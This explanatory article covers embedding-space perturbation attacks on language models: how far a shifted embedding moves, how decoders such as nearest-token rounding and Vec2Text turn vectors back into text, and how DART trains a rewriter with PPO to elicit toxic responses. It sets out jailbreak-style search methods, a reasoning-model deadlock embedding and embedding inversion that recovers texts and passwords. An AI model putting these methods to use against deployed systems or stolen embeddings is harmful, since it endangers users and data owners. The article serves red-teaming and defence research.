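# Embedding-space perturbation attacks on language models: how far a prompt is changed and what the changes reveal

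## What is an embedding-space perturbation?

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text as a point in a space of many dimensions. An embedding-space perturbation is a vector added to an embedding to shift that point. People who test language models for safety, which is called red-teaming, use these perturbations to look for failures close to a prompt they care about. They shift the prompt's embedding a limited distance, usually turn the result back into text, and check whether the model under test (the target model) now gives a harmful response.

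The idea came from image recognition. An image already consists of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice and still change a classifier's answer. Words are discrete, so text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Searching over embeddings instead of words makes such small changes possible, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any text.

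### From text to vectors

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row, called the token embedding, in a table of vectors learned in training. If each row holds 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 12 tokens becomes 12 vectors of 4,096 numbers. The layers above the table do arithmetic on any vectors they receive. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for a program that runs language models, describes the look-up and adds that a model can also process vectors that match no row in its table.

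A sentence embedding, by contrast, is a single fixed-size vector that a separate embedding model computes for a whole text of any length. The embedding model is trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other, which is why search systems use these vectors. The target model never receives the vector, so anyone who changes it must produce a new text from the changed vector to send to the target.

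Shifting one token embedding changes the input at one position in the prompt, whereas shifting a sentence embedding could change any of the words, because every number in the vector depends on the whole text.

### How far is a move?

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a prompt has a two-dimensional embedding, (3, 4). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so this embedding has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adding the perturbation (1, −1), which has length √2, or about 1.41, changes the embedding to (4, 3). The budget, written ε, is the maximum perturbation length the tester allows. This perturbation is within a budget of 1.5 but exceeds a budget of 1.

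Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) takes a perturbation of length 5, far over either budget, but the cosine similarity between the original and doubled vectors is 1. A budget and a minimum similarity are therefore equivalent only when both embeddings have length 1. The similarity then equals 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between them, so a move of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.875 and a move of 2 gives −1.

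A value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the embeddings and whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained text classifiers to withstand bounded shifts. Training could have made the shifts trivial by producing very large embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings first. They also set one limit for all the token vectors of a text, joined into one vector. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) limits each token's vector separately. At the same ε, this per-token rule lets a 16-token prompt as a whole move up to four times as far (√16 = 4).

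### The search, and why it stays near a prompt

Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, state the attack as a constrained search. Given a reference prompt P, find a new prompt P′ that solves:

maximise R(P, M(P′)) subject to dist(P, P′) ≤ ε

Here M is the target model, M(P′) is its response to the new prompt, R is a score that rises with the harmfulness of the response, and dist is any measure of distance between prompts. The paper's own method, DART, learns to rewrite a set of reference prompts, so it maximises the average score across the set while keeping every prompt within the limit. The formula limits how far the finished prompt is from the original, but in practice the tester limits how far the vector moves, and the resulting text can be closer to the original or further from it than the vector is.

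An attack can search within a fixed distance of the original prompt and return the worst response it finds. It can instead search for the shortest move that produces a failure and return that distance. The distance is only an upper bound, because the search may have missed a closer failure.

Without the limit, the highest-scoring prompt could be about anything, or could be a string of random-looking tokens that nobody would type. Nöther and colleagues have in mind a developer who wants to know which topics a model fails on, and the reference prompts specify those topics. They also argue that a harmless user might accidentally trigger a failure if the prompt that causes it is close to an ordinary one. Testing only the unmodified reference prompts isn't enough, they say, because small changes, such as a different word order or a few extra characters, can considerably alter how harmful the response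 is.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supports that answer. The study tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one of the others. The most dangerous rewording varied by model. Unusually, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to a larger share of the original prompts (14.9%) than of any of the four rewordings, yet 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe response in at least one form, because different requests failed under different wordings.

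Randomness in the models' output does not explain this. Zhou and colleagues sent each original prompt five times to two of the models, at the setting that minimises randomness, and none of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found even more instability in dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. They tested 20 models on sets of five wordings of the same request, and on average 25.37% of the sets drew both safe and unsafe responses. Some of that may be chance, since they ran many of the models at default settings, where output varies between runs.

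*ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how autonomous models trade safety against getting a job done, paraphrased the goals in its scenarios and found that scores moved by about 5 points at most. This counter-example is weaker than it looks because those scores are averages. In the five-form experiment, the averages also mostly moved little, while individual requests flipped in both directions. A stable average can therefore hide considerable instability between prompts, which matters because a neighbourhood search works prompt by prompt.

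These studies show that failures exist near prompts that look safe, which is the reason to search there. None of them changed an embedding vector, so they don't show whether perturbation is a good way to find those failures.

### Who can carry out the attack

How a tester searches for a perturbation depends on their access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has minimal or no knowledge and can usually only send queries. It calls the range in between "gray-box". For the attacks here, white-box access mainly adds the gradient, the direction in which a very small shift raises the score fastest. An attacker who has the gradient g can take the step ε·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g, which uses the entire budget in that direction.

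Knowing the gradient helps a lot, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient and so hardly changes the score. When Miyato and colleagues replaced their gradient-based shifts with random ones as a control, the random shifts did worse in every comparison. A black-box tester doesn't have the gradient and has to rely on queries, trying a candidate, scoring the response and trying another. Some testers use a gradient from a different model. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computed gradients on the researchers' own model and used only the final decision of the model under attack.

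Access also decides what can happen after the move, and here the designs divide.

**Direct embedding input.** The attacker gives the model the shifted token embeddings instead of text. Anyone running the model on their own machine can do this, but customers of hosted services normally cannot, because those services accept only text. vLLM can accept embeddings from users if the server's operator enables the feature. Its documentation says to enable it only for trusted users, since embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the program. This kind of attack has the fewest constraints, but its results apply least directly to prompts someone could type.

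In **nearest-token decoding**, the attacker replaces each shifted vector with the closest token vector in the vocabulary and sends the resulting text. Anyone who can query the target can use this method, and the table of vectors can come from another model. A small shift often leaves the text unchanged because the closest vector is still the original token's.

**Decoding a whole-sentence vector into new text.** The attacker computes a sentence embedding of the reference prompt, shifts it, and uses a trained decoder to turn the shifted embedding into new text, as in DART. The attacker needs an embedding model and a matching decoder, and can run both privately. The only access to the target model this requires is to its responses.

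Some methods fall between these. Yuan and colleagues shifted token embeddings, as in nearest-token decoding, but then ran them through several layers of a language model and used its output layer to select the words, so each selection depended on the surrounding words.

### Where the method came from

Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err, predate modern language models. NIST traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and dates the gradient-based methods to 2013. Early work on images already searched for the shortest perturbation that would change the classifier's answer.

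Miyato and colleagues brought the bounded shift to word embeddings in 2016 to improve text classifiers rather than attack them. At each training step, they approximated the most damaging shift within the budget and trained the classifier to give a stable answer despite it. On a set of film reviews, the version that could also learn from unlabelled text cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They said the method was not a defence against attackers, because the shifted vector corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

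Both reasons are now weak, because decoders turn shifted vectors into words and anyone can reach the embedding layer of a model whose weights are public. Developers have since started using the same bounded shift as a defence. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* analyses continuous adversarial training, in which developers shift the embeddings of harmful prompts in the most damaging direction within ε and train the model on the result. This takes less computation than searching for adversarial text.

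A year after the film reviews, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) turned shifted vectors back into readable text in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They objected that existing attacks on text tended to produce ungrammatical sentences. They trained a generator to turn vectors of 100 numbers into sentences, and a second network to find the vector for a given sentence. To carry out the reversed search, for the shortest move that causes a failure, they sampled points around that vector, widening the range step by step. They decoded each point into a sentence and ran a black-box classifier on it. Of the sentences that changed its output, they kept the one whose vector was closest to the original.

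One example concerns classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. The premise describes a man grilling, and "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. The search changed this sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", which one classifier labeled as following from the premise. Against a different classifier, the search returned "A man is winning a race". This is good English but describes something else entirely, so changes in meaning were a problem from the start.

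Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, applied black-box search to the prompts of generative models. Their search proposes a vector for each token position, replaces each vector with its nearest token, sends the resulting prompt to the model, and uses a score of the output to choose the next vectors. Even four positions of 768 numbers each make a space of 3,072 dimensions, far more than standard methods for black-box search with a limited number of queries can handle. One of their two search methods therefore searched only a small region around the best prompt so far, adjusting the region's size as it went. For text generators, they used a smaller embedding table with 128 numbers per token.

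Maus and colleagues did not keep their search near a reference prompt, because they reasoned that a prompt, unlike a sentence to be classified, has no clean original to measure changes against. Instead, they limited which tokens the search could use. In one setting they added tokens in front of a fixed prompt, and an image generator asked for a mountain consistently drew dogs. Two years later, DART restored the reference prompt and the budget. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) reports that the continuous-space attacks it builds on still snap vectors to the nearest tokens, a step it replaces with a learned mapping from vectors to prompts.

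## How is a changed embedding turned back into text?

A vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, so token embeddings are isolated points. Adding a small perturbation to one almost always produces a vector that belongs to no token. Sentence embeddings have the same problem even though there are far more texts than tokens, because each text has only one embedding and a perturbed vector almost never matches another text's embedding.

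A decoder has to choose a text whose embedding is close to the shifted vector but doesn't match it exactly. If the distance between the two is larger than the perturbation, the decoded text may have little to do with the shift the tester chose.

### Rounding to the nearest token

Nearest-token decoding is the simplest method, but it can erase a perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), and the prompt contains A. A shift of 0.4 along the first axis gives (0.4, 0), which is closer to A than to B, so the decoder returns A and the perturbation is lost. A shift of 0.6 gives (0.6, 0), which is closer to B, so the decoder returns B. B is 1.0 from A, so if the perturbation limit is 0.6, the decoded text exceeds it even though the shifted vector did not.

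Whether a shift changes the decoded token depends on its direction as well as its length. A diagonal shift to (0.4, 0.4) has length 0.57, but B and C are both 0.72 away from that point, so the decoder still returns A. The decoder also returns A after a shift of any length to the left, because no other token lies on that side.

For any vocabulary, a decoder that picks the nearest token by straight-line distance will return the original token if the shift is shorter than half the distance from that token to its nearest neighbor. If the decoder returns a different token, that token is at most twice the length of the shift from the original, because the shifted vector is at least as close to the new token as to the original.

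In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small shifts change the recovered text in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using six tasks such as classifying tweets and summarising news. They moved each input's token embeddings one gradient step, with a budget of 0.1 for the whole input, and matched each shifted vector to the most similar token in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. On all six tasks, 0.00% of the tokens changed. The original tokens were clearly the best matches, since the smallest reported gap between a vector's similarity to its original token and to the best alternative is about 0.07.

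Much of this is explained by the budget, which was spread over the whole input and left an average shift of only 0.0013 to 0.0075 per token, depending on the task. But shifts of this kind can still hurt performance if the model receives them directly. In a separate test, gradient-based shifts cut a fine-tuned model's average score across the six tasks from 53.15 to 32.34. A tester who decoded the small shifts by nearest token would resend the original prompt and learn nothing new. Liu and colleagues present the matching as a diagnostic, not as an attack through text, and a large enough budget would change some tokens.

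A vector that can take any value has the opposite problem, because it may end up far from every token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a single vector that stops a reasoning model from finishing its answer when placed before a maths problem. On 50 problems, the 8-billion-parameter model R1-Llama reached the 4,000-token limit every time with the vector and 2% of the time without it. When the researchers replaced the vector with its nearest token, the loss (the quantity that training had reduced) typically returned to its level before training. They concluded that the distance between the vector and the token that replaces it (the projection error) is often too large for the attack to keep working.

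They tried several ways around this:

- They trained two vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could tolerate small changes. After rounding to the nearest token, it was high along the whole line, ends included.
- They added random noise during training to make the vector more tolerant. Training still worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per entry, ten times the spread of the model's own token embeddings, but rounding still ruined the result.
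- They rounded the vector every 300 steps during training and then carried on. The loss recovered each time, but the next rounding pushed it up again and the jumps didn't get smaller.

Other distance measures, fewer dimensions and a sequence of ten vectors didn't help either.

The noise result is puzzling, since a vector that still works after so much noise should also work when moved to a nearby token. The vector may have become very long, which would make the noise small by comparison. Nothing in its training limited its length. In the film-review classifiers of 2016, rescaling the embeddings prevented training from reducing the effect of perturbations in this way.

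This is good evidence that rounding can destroy an attack, but it is limited to loss curves, not success rates, from one model on ten test problems. The vector also had no reference prompt and no budget. An attack that starts at a real token and stays near it has a smaller projection error, but it may have no effect.

### Using a language model to pick the words

Nearest-token decoding treats each position separately, so the new words may not fit together. To make each choice depend on the surrounding words, Yuan and colleagues used a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Its output layer, the masked-language-model head, multiplies the model's internal vector at each position by a learned matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The head can score any internal vector, including one that no real text would produce.

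The search changes the vectors in small steps. After each step, the program decodes the current vectors and may try the resulting text on the target. If the text fails, the search continues from the shifted vectors rather than from the embeddings of the decoded words, so that small shifts can add up to a new token. In the three-token example, with steps of 0.2 along the first axis, the shifted vector reaches 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the token changes to B. If the search returned to the decoded token's embedding after every step, it would never get past 0.2, and the token would always be A.

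To keep the decoded text close to the original, Yuan and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards shifts from which the head can still reconstruct the input. On short film-review sentences, the attack changed a BERT classifier's answer 97% of the time, and the rewritten sentences had an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals. Without the extra term, the success rate rose to 100%, but similarity fell to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) grew from 344 to 876. Decoding from later layers also gave texts closer to the original but fewer successes.

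Three human judges then rated 100 original film-review sentences and 100 rewritten ones. Their average score for grammar and fluency was 4.63 out of 5 for the originals and 3.52 for the rewrites. They also labelled each sentence positive or negative, and agreed with the original label for 92% of the originals but 68% of the rewrites. So in many of the apparent successes, the classifier's changed answer may have been correct, because the sentence no longer expressed the same opinion. Agreement was lower still, at 48%, for rewrites by BERT-Attack, a competing word-substitution attack.

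All the targets were classifiers, and the texts averaged between 17 and 39 words. The head produces one token per position, so it can replace tokens but can't add or remove any.

### Searching over whole-sentence vectors

A sentence embedding doesn't fix the number of words, so its decoder can write a different sentence. Skapars, Manino and colleagues used this in *Was it Slander?* (2024) to investigate complaints about a model. In these complaints, someone publishes an offensive output without the prompt, and the developer wants to find a prompt that could have caused it.

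The decoder was half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a vector (here 512 numbers) and reconstructs the text from it. A particle swarm optimisation program searched the vectors. It started with 500 points and moved each one towards the best position that point had found and the best that any point had found. At every position, the program decoded the vector into a prompt and measured how likely the target model was to produce the published output.

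The search counted as successful if it found a prompt that made the output at least as likely as the true prompt did. The better of two versions, started from random points, had succeeded in 31% of cases after 350 minutes, up from 9% at the start. A genetic algorithm, which randomly edits a prompt's tokens and keeps the best results, reached 42%. Neither method recovered the true prompt in any case, even though the prompts were under 15 tokens long.

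The decoder seems to be part of the problem. In another experiment, both searches started from the published output. The genetic algorithm's starting texts scored 40 out of 100 for words shared with the true prompt. The particle swarm had to pass the same text through the autoencoder first, which lowered the score to 11, so most of the shared words were lost before the search began. The swarm made no progress from there, and its success rate stayed at 63%. This result comes from one autoencoder, trained on Wikipedia articles, and doesn't show that sentence vectors are unsuitable for search.

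### Vec2Text: guess, compare and correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a much more accurate decoder, Vec2Text, for a different purpose. Companies often store embeddings in databases without the texts, and the researchers wanted to know whether someone who stole the embeddings could reconstruct the texts, a task called embedding inversion. Vec2Text looks for the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e), where φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen vector. It has to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

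It works in four steps:

1. First guess: a language model that has learned from pairs of texts and embeddings receives e and writes a text.
2. Re-embedding: the embedding model computes the vector of that text, ê.
3. Comparison: the program calculates the difference e − ê, which is the move that the guess still has to make.
4. Correction: a second language model receives e, ê, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a new text.

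Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 50 rounds. The most accurate version uses a form of beam search. It keeps b candidates at once, generates b corrections of each, and retains the b texts whose embeddings are closest to e.

In one of their examples, the target is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but called him only an artist, born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third corrected the day and town, and the fourth added a missing comma. A guess can therefore have a similarity of 0.99 and still give the wrong date and place, which matters when a small detail decides whether a request is harmful.

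Most of the accuracy comes from re-embedding each guess. With one candidate at a time, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while a version that was not given the embedding of its own guess recovered 4.2%. The first guess hardly matters. After 20 rounds, starting from random tokens led to almost the same accuracy as starting from the trained model's guess.

Length matters a great deal, as the share of texts recovered exactly shows:

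| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open model), 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Even in the last row, most of the individual words were right (84 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens). On unfamiliar kinds of text, the method exactly recovered 66% of short questions, which averaged 16 tokens, but did far worse on news articles cut to 128 tokens.

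In the experiment most relevant to perturbation attacks, Morris and colleagues added random noise to GTR embeddings before turning them back into text. They compared the recovered text with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The score was 80.4 without noise, 72.3 with noise of standard deviation 0.001 per entry, and 10.3 with noise of 0.01. With noise of 0.01, the embeddings still worked almost as well for search, with a quality score of 0.296 compared with 0.302 without noise. GTR embeddings have 768 entries, so this noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. If the original embedding has length 1, its similarity to the noisy one is still about 0.96.

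A shift that looks modest by cosine similarity can leave the decoder unable to recover the wording. This may not matter to an attacker, who wants a different text anyway. The attacker needs to know whether the new text's embedding is close to the shifted vector, but the noise experiment doesn't measure that. It uses BLEU, which compares the output with the original text. The experiment also used a random shift and a decoder trained only on embeddings without added noise. Morris and colleagues suggest that training with noise might help.

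### What later work on inversion has changed

The original result has been reproduced, but only under some conditions. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published models and recovered 94% of the 32-token texts exactly, slightly more than the original 92%. They also confirmed that noise disrupts the method. But for 32-token texts embedded with ada-002, they recovered only 4.8%, compared with 60.9% originally. The model trained for that length was never released, so they used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. In further tests, both released decoders did best at the length they had trained on, so a tester can't assume that a decoder trained on long texts will work on a one-line request.

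In other experiments, the decoder recovered 36% of simple leaked passwords, so its output isn't limited to ordinary sentences. It was also sensitive to slight rounding of its input. Storing each number of an embedding in 8 bits barely affected search but lowered the BLEU score on one collection of texts from 59.1 to 19.0.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for newer commercial embedding models. Their texts were 60 to 80 characters long and included instructions to a chatbot, so they resemble red-teaming prompts more than encyclopedia passages do. The method recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 18.5% from Mistral's model and 11.1% from the older GTR-base, so the newer embeddings were easier to invert in this test. These rates are far below 92% partly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only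 five corrections and used no beam search. They also trained each decoder only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

When the decoder missed the exact words, its output was usually still close to the topic. On a separate measure of text similarity, the output scored above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose with all three embedding models, but only 47 to 68 for snippets of computer code. Exact recovery also fell when a language model had first paraphrased the instructions, from 24.5% to 19.8% for the OpenAI embeddings. The decoder may do better on common phrasings, although other differences between the two sets could also explain the drop.

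Most of the computation goes into training the decoder. This took about 61 hours on five GPUs for each commercial embedding model, and a decoder trained for one embedding model doesn't work for another. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer methods that need less training. ALGEN, by Chen and colleagues (2025), trains one decoder on the attacker's own embeddings and then learns a linear map into that space from a few examples. Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues (2026), needs no training in advance. A general language model proposes sentences, and the program scores them with a linear map that it keeps updating as it queries the embedding model.

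This is convenient for red-teaming but not a breakthrough, because a tester can pick an embedding model that already has a good decoder, while someone who steals embeddings has to invert whatever the victim used. DART, for instance, uses Vec2Text. Having a language model propose the sentences may matter more, because it should help fluency even when the shifted vector is far from the embedding of any real text.

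### Choosing a decoder

The four decoders suit different tests:

| Decoder | What the tester needs | Text length | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest token | A table of token embeddings | Any, one token at a time | Nothing makes the words fit together | Small shifts vanish, and a changed token can exceed the budget |
| Masked-language-model head | A masked language model with its weights | Tested on averages of 17 to 39 words | 3.52 out of 5, against 4.63 for originals | Judges agreed with the original label for 68% of rewrites |
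| Autoencoder with particle swarm | A trained autoencoder and the target's output probabilities | Tested on prompts under 15 tokens | Not measured | Loses most of the words before the search starts |
| Vec2Text | Queries to an embedding model and a decoder trained for it | Best near its training length, weak on long texts | Not measured separately | Up to 92% exact on clean 32-token texts, but sensitive to noise |

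Diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it at once, offer a further route.

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. The judges rated texts that an attack had changed on purpose, while the Vec2Text figure comes from embeddings of real texts, where a correct answer exists. A perturbed vector usually has no correct answer, but Vec2Text still returns the closest text it can find, which may be well outside the budget. The tester can check this by embedding the finished prompt and measuring its distance from the reference prompt, which requires one more query to the embedding model.

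A second check is to decode the reference prompt's embedding without shifting it. In the test by Elaasar and Lopes, about three quarters of unperturbed general instructions were reworded when decoded. Rewording alone can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, as the experiment with five forms of each request showed. If the target also fails on the text decoded from the unshifted embedding, the tester has found a real failure near the reference prompt, but the perturbation didn't cause it.

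## How does DART rewrite a prompt within a set budget?

DART (Diffusion for Auditing and Red-Teaming), an attack that Nöther and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, trains a small neural network to shift a prompt's sentence embedding until the target model responds harmfully. Zhao and colleagues had to run a new search around each sentence they attacked, whereas DART learns from many prompts at once and can then rewrite a new prompt with a single prediction.

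### The formal problem

The tester supplies a set of reference prompts and trains a rewriter, T, whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters, θ. The aim is to find the parameters that solve:

maximise the average of R(P, M(T_θ(P))) over all reference prompts P

subject to dist(P, T_θ(P)) ≤ ε for every P

M and R are again the target model and the harmfulness score, and T_θ(P) is the rewritten prompt. The score is averaged over prompts, but the limit applies to each prompt separately, so a rewrite very close to its original can't make up for one that is too far away. The limit is on the distance between two finished texts, the original prompt and the rewritten one.

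Nöther and colleagues took their reference prompts from two datasets. The first contains people's deliberate attempts to provoke an AI assistant, and the second contains ordinary instructions that represent harmless use. With the second dataset, the search tests whether a harmless request has a harmful neighbour.

### One training step

For each reference prompt P, the training program does the following:

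1. **Embed.** An embedding model computes the sentence embedding of the prompt, e.
2. **Predict.** A T5-base model reads both P and e and outputs a vector μ, the mean perturbation. T5-base is a small language model that normally writes text, but here it has a new output layer that produces a vector with as many entries as e.
3. **Sample.** The program draws the perturbation n at random from a normal distribution centred on μ, with standard deviation σ.
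4. **Subtract.** The shifted embedding is e − n.
5. **Decode.** Vec2Text, the decoder that guesses a text and then corrects it, turns the shifted embedding into a new prompt.
6. **Query.** The target model responds to the new prompt. It always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same response.
7. **Score.** A toxicity classifier scores the response.
8. **Update.** Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the score to adjust the T5 model.

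PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that tries out actions, here perturbations, and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. It keeps each update small so that a few misleading scores can't undo what the model has learned.

In DART, an update gains nothing further from making a good perturbation more than 10% likelier than it was before. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of limit in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour was 0 and the best result was 1. The average score was 0.82 with a limit of 20% and −0.39 with no limit.

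The random sampling in step 3 lets the program find out whether a perturbation slightly different from μ works better. The program reduces σ as training goes on, and the finished attacker uses μ directly.

PPO needs only the score of each attempt, not a gradient through Vec2Text or the target model, so black-box access to the target is enough.

The classifier, Hugging Face's *ToxicityModel*, has about 125 million parameters and was trained on toxic and non-toxic English. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for insults to use against a brother. A polite refusal scores 9.6 and a list of insults scores −7.3. High scores therefore mean harmless text, so DART has to reverse the sign to maximise harm. The classifier should recognise abusive language well, but it may miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

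In the published algorithm, the classifier scores the response together with the reference prompt, not the rewritten one, so offensive words in the rewrite raise the score only if they lead to an offensive response. The score doesn't measure whether the response is still related to the original request, so only the budget keeps the search on topic.

The paper describes the reward as a probability of toxicity in one place and as the classifier's raw score in another. The raw score makes more sense for training, because a network trained on probabilities would get almost no signal until it was close to success. With the sign reversed, an improvement in the raw score from −9 to −7 is a gain of 2 points, but the probability of toxicity rises only from about 0.01% to 0.09%.

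### How the loss limits the perturbation

To keep perturbations short, Nöther and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

penalty = max(0, ‖μ‖ − ε)

loss = −(PPO objective) + β × penalty

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the predicted perturbation and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose μ is (0.56, −0.42), which has length 0.7, and the budget is 0.5. The penalty is max(0, 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.2. If β is 10 (an arbitrary value), this adds 2 to the loss. A perturbation of length 0.4 has a penalty of max(0, −0.1) = 0, so the loss doesn't favour shorter perturbations among those within the budget.

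The penalty is soft, so training can exceed the budget if the gain in harmfulness outweighs the penalty. If lengthening μ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the rest of the loss by 1, the total loss still falls as long as β is below 5.

A soft penalty can sometimes replace a hard limit. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) added a penalty of the same form to PPO to keep simulated agents within safety limits. They proved that a large enough weight gives exactly the same best solutions as a hard limit. They also showed that the worst-case error of their training method grows with the weight, so a tester can't simply choose a very large one. According to *CSPO* (2026), another paper on safe reinforcement learning, a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically needs an infinitely large weight to match a hard limit.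 A penalty with a sharp corner at the limit can match it with a finite weight, but only under additional conditions.

DART's penalty has such a corner, so a high enough β could in principle make the budget nearly binding. It is hard to tell whether it did, because Nöther and colleagues don't list β among their training settings, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks, reports no public code for DART. Such weights are generally difficult to choose. Schulman and colleagues discuss a different penalty, on how much each update changes the model, and warn that a single weight rarely suits different problems or even one entire training run.

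The penalty also applies only to μ, but during training the program decodes a randomly sampled perturbation, n. If the embeddings have 768 entries, as GTR-base's do, and σ is 0.02, the random part of n typically has length 0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.55. With a μ of length 0.5, the whole perturbation has a length of about 0.75.

After training, DART uses μ directly and this problem disappears. But the penalty applies only during training, so nothing shortens a μ that exceeds the budget on a new prompt. Simple rescaling would fix this, since multiplying the example vector by 0.5/0.7 gives (0.4, −0.3), which has a length of exactly 0.5, but the published algorithm has no such step. Nöther and colleagues also chose the version of the network that produced the most toxic responses on their validation prompts, which may have favoured versions that exceeded the budget.

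Even a strict limit on μ wouldn't enforce the formal constraint, which applies to the finished text. Vec2Text rarely produces text whose embedding matches the shifted vector exactly. If the shift has length 0.5 and the decoder misses by 0.3, the new prompt's embedding can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 from the original. The misses seem to be large in practice. At a budget of 0.1, the average cosine similarity between original and rewritten prompts was between 0.86 and 0.92, while a shift of 0.1 between embeddings of length 1 would give a similarity of 0.995.

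Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the budget as a "hard" ball around the reference prompt, and their formal problem requires every discovered prompt to lie inside it. The training method doesn't enforce this requirement.

Nöther and colleagues did check the finished text in one of their comparison methods, a language model trained with PPO to rewrite prompts word by word. The model received a fixed reward of −10 whenever the cosine similarity between its rewrite and the original fell below a set minimum. Like DART's, this is a penalty, but it applies to the finished text, which is what the budget should limit. When they removed it, the average similarity dropped to 0.15, far below the minimum of 0.5. DART could use the same rule with at most one more query to the embedding model, since Vec2Text already embeds its own guesses.

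### What DART takes from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to real data in many small steps until only noise is left. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes continuous text models, which add and remove noise in embeddings, from discrete ones, which corrupt and restore tokens. Early research mostly used continuous models, but discrete ones have since become more popular.

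DART borrows from the continuous kind. One example is Diffusion-LM, introduced in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a random vector for each word position, removes noise from all the vectors together over many steps, and then replaces each vector with a word. At each step, a classifier can push the vectors towards a desired property, such as a particular sentence structure. The final vectors often did not correspond to a single word. One remedy was to move the predicted vectors to the nearest word embeddings between denoising steps.

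DART keeps the idea of a network that predicts a noise vector in embedding space, which is presumably why it subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it. But it starts from a real prompt instead of random noise, and it takes one step instead of many. Its network learns which direction leads to more harmful responses, rather than how to remove noise, although Nöther and colleagues call that direction noise.

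Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly class DART with learned-perturbation attacks rather than true denoising models. They still describe its training as diffusion-style, which seems to overstate the resemblance, since the loss consists of PPO and a length penalty.

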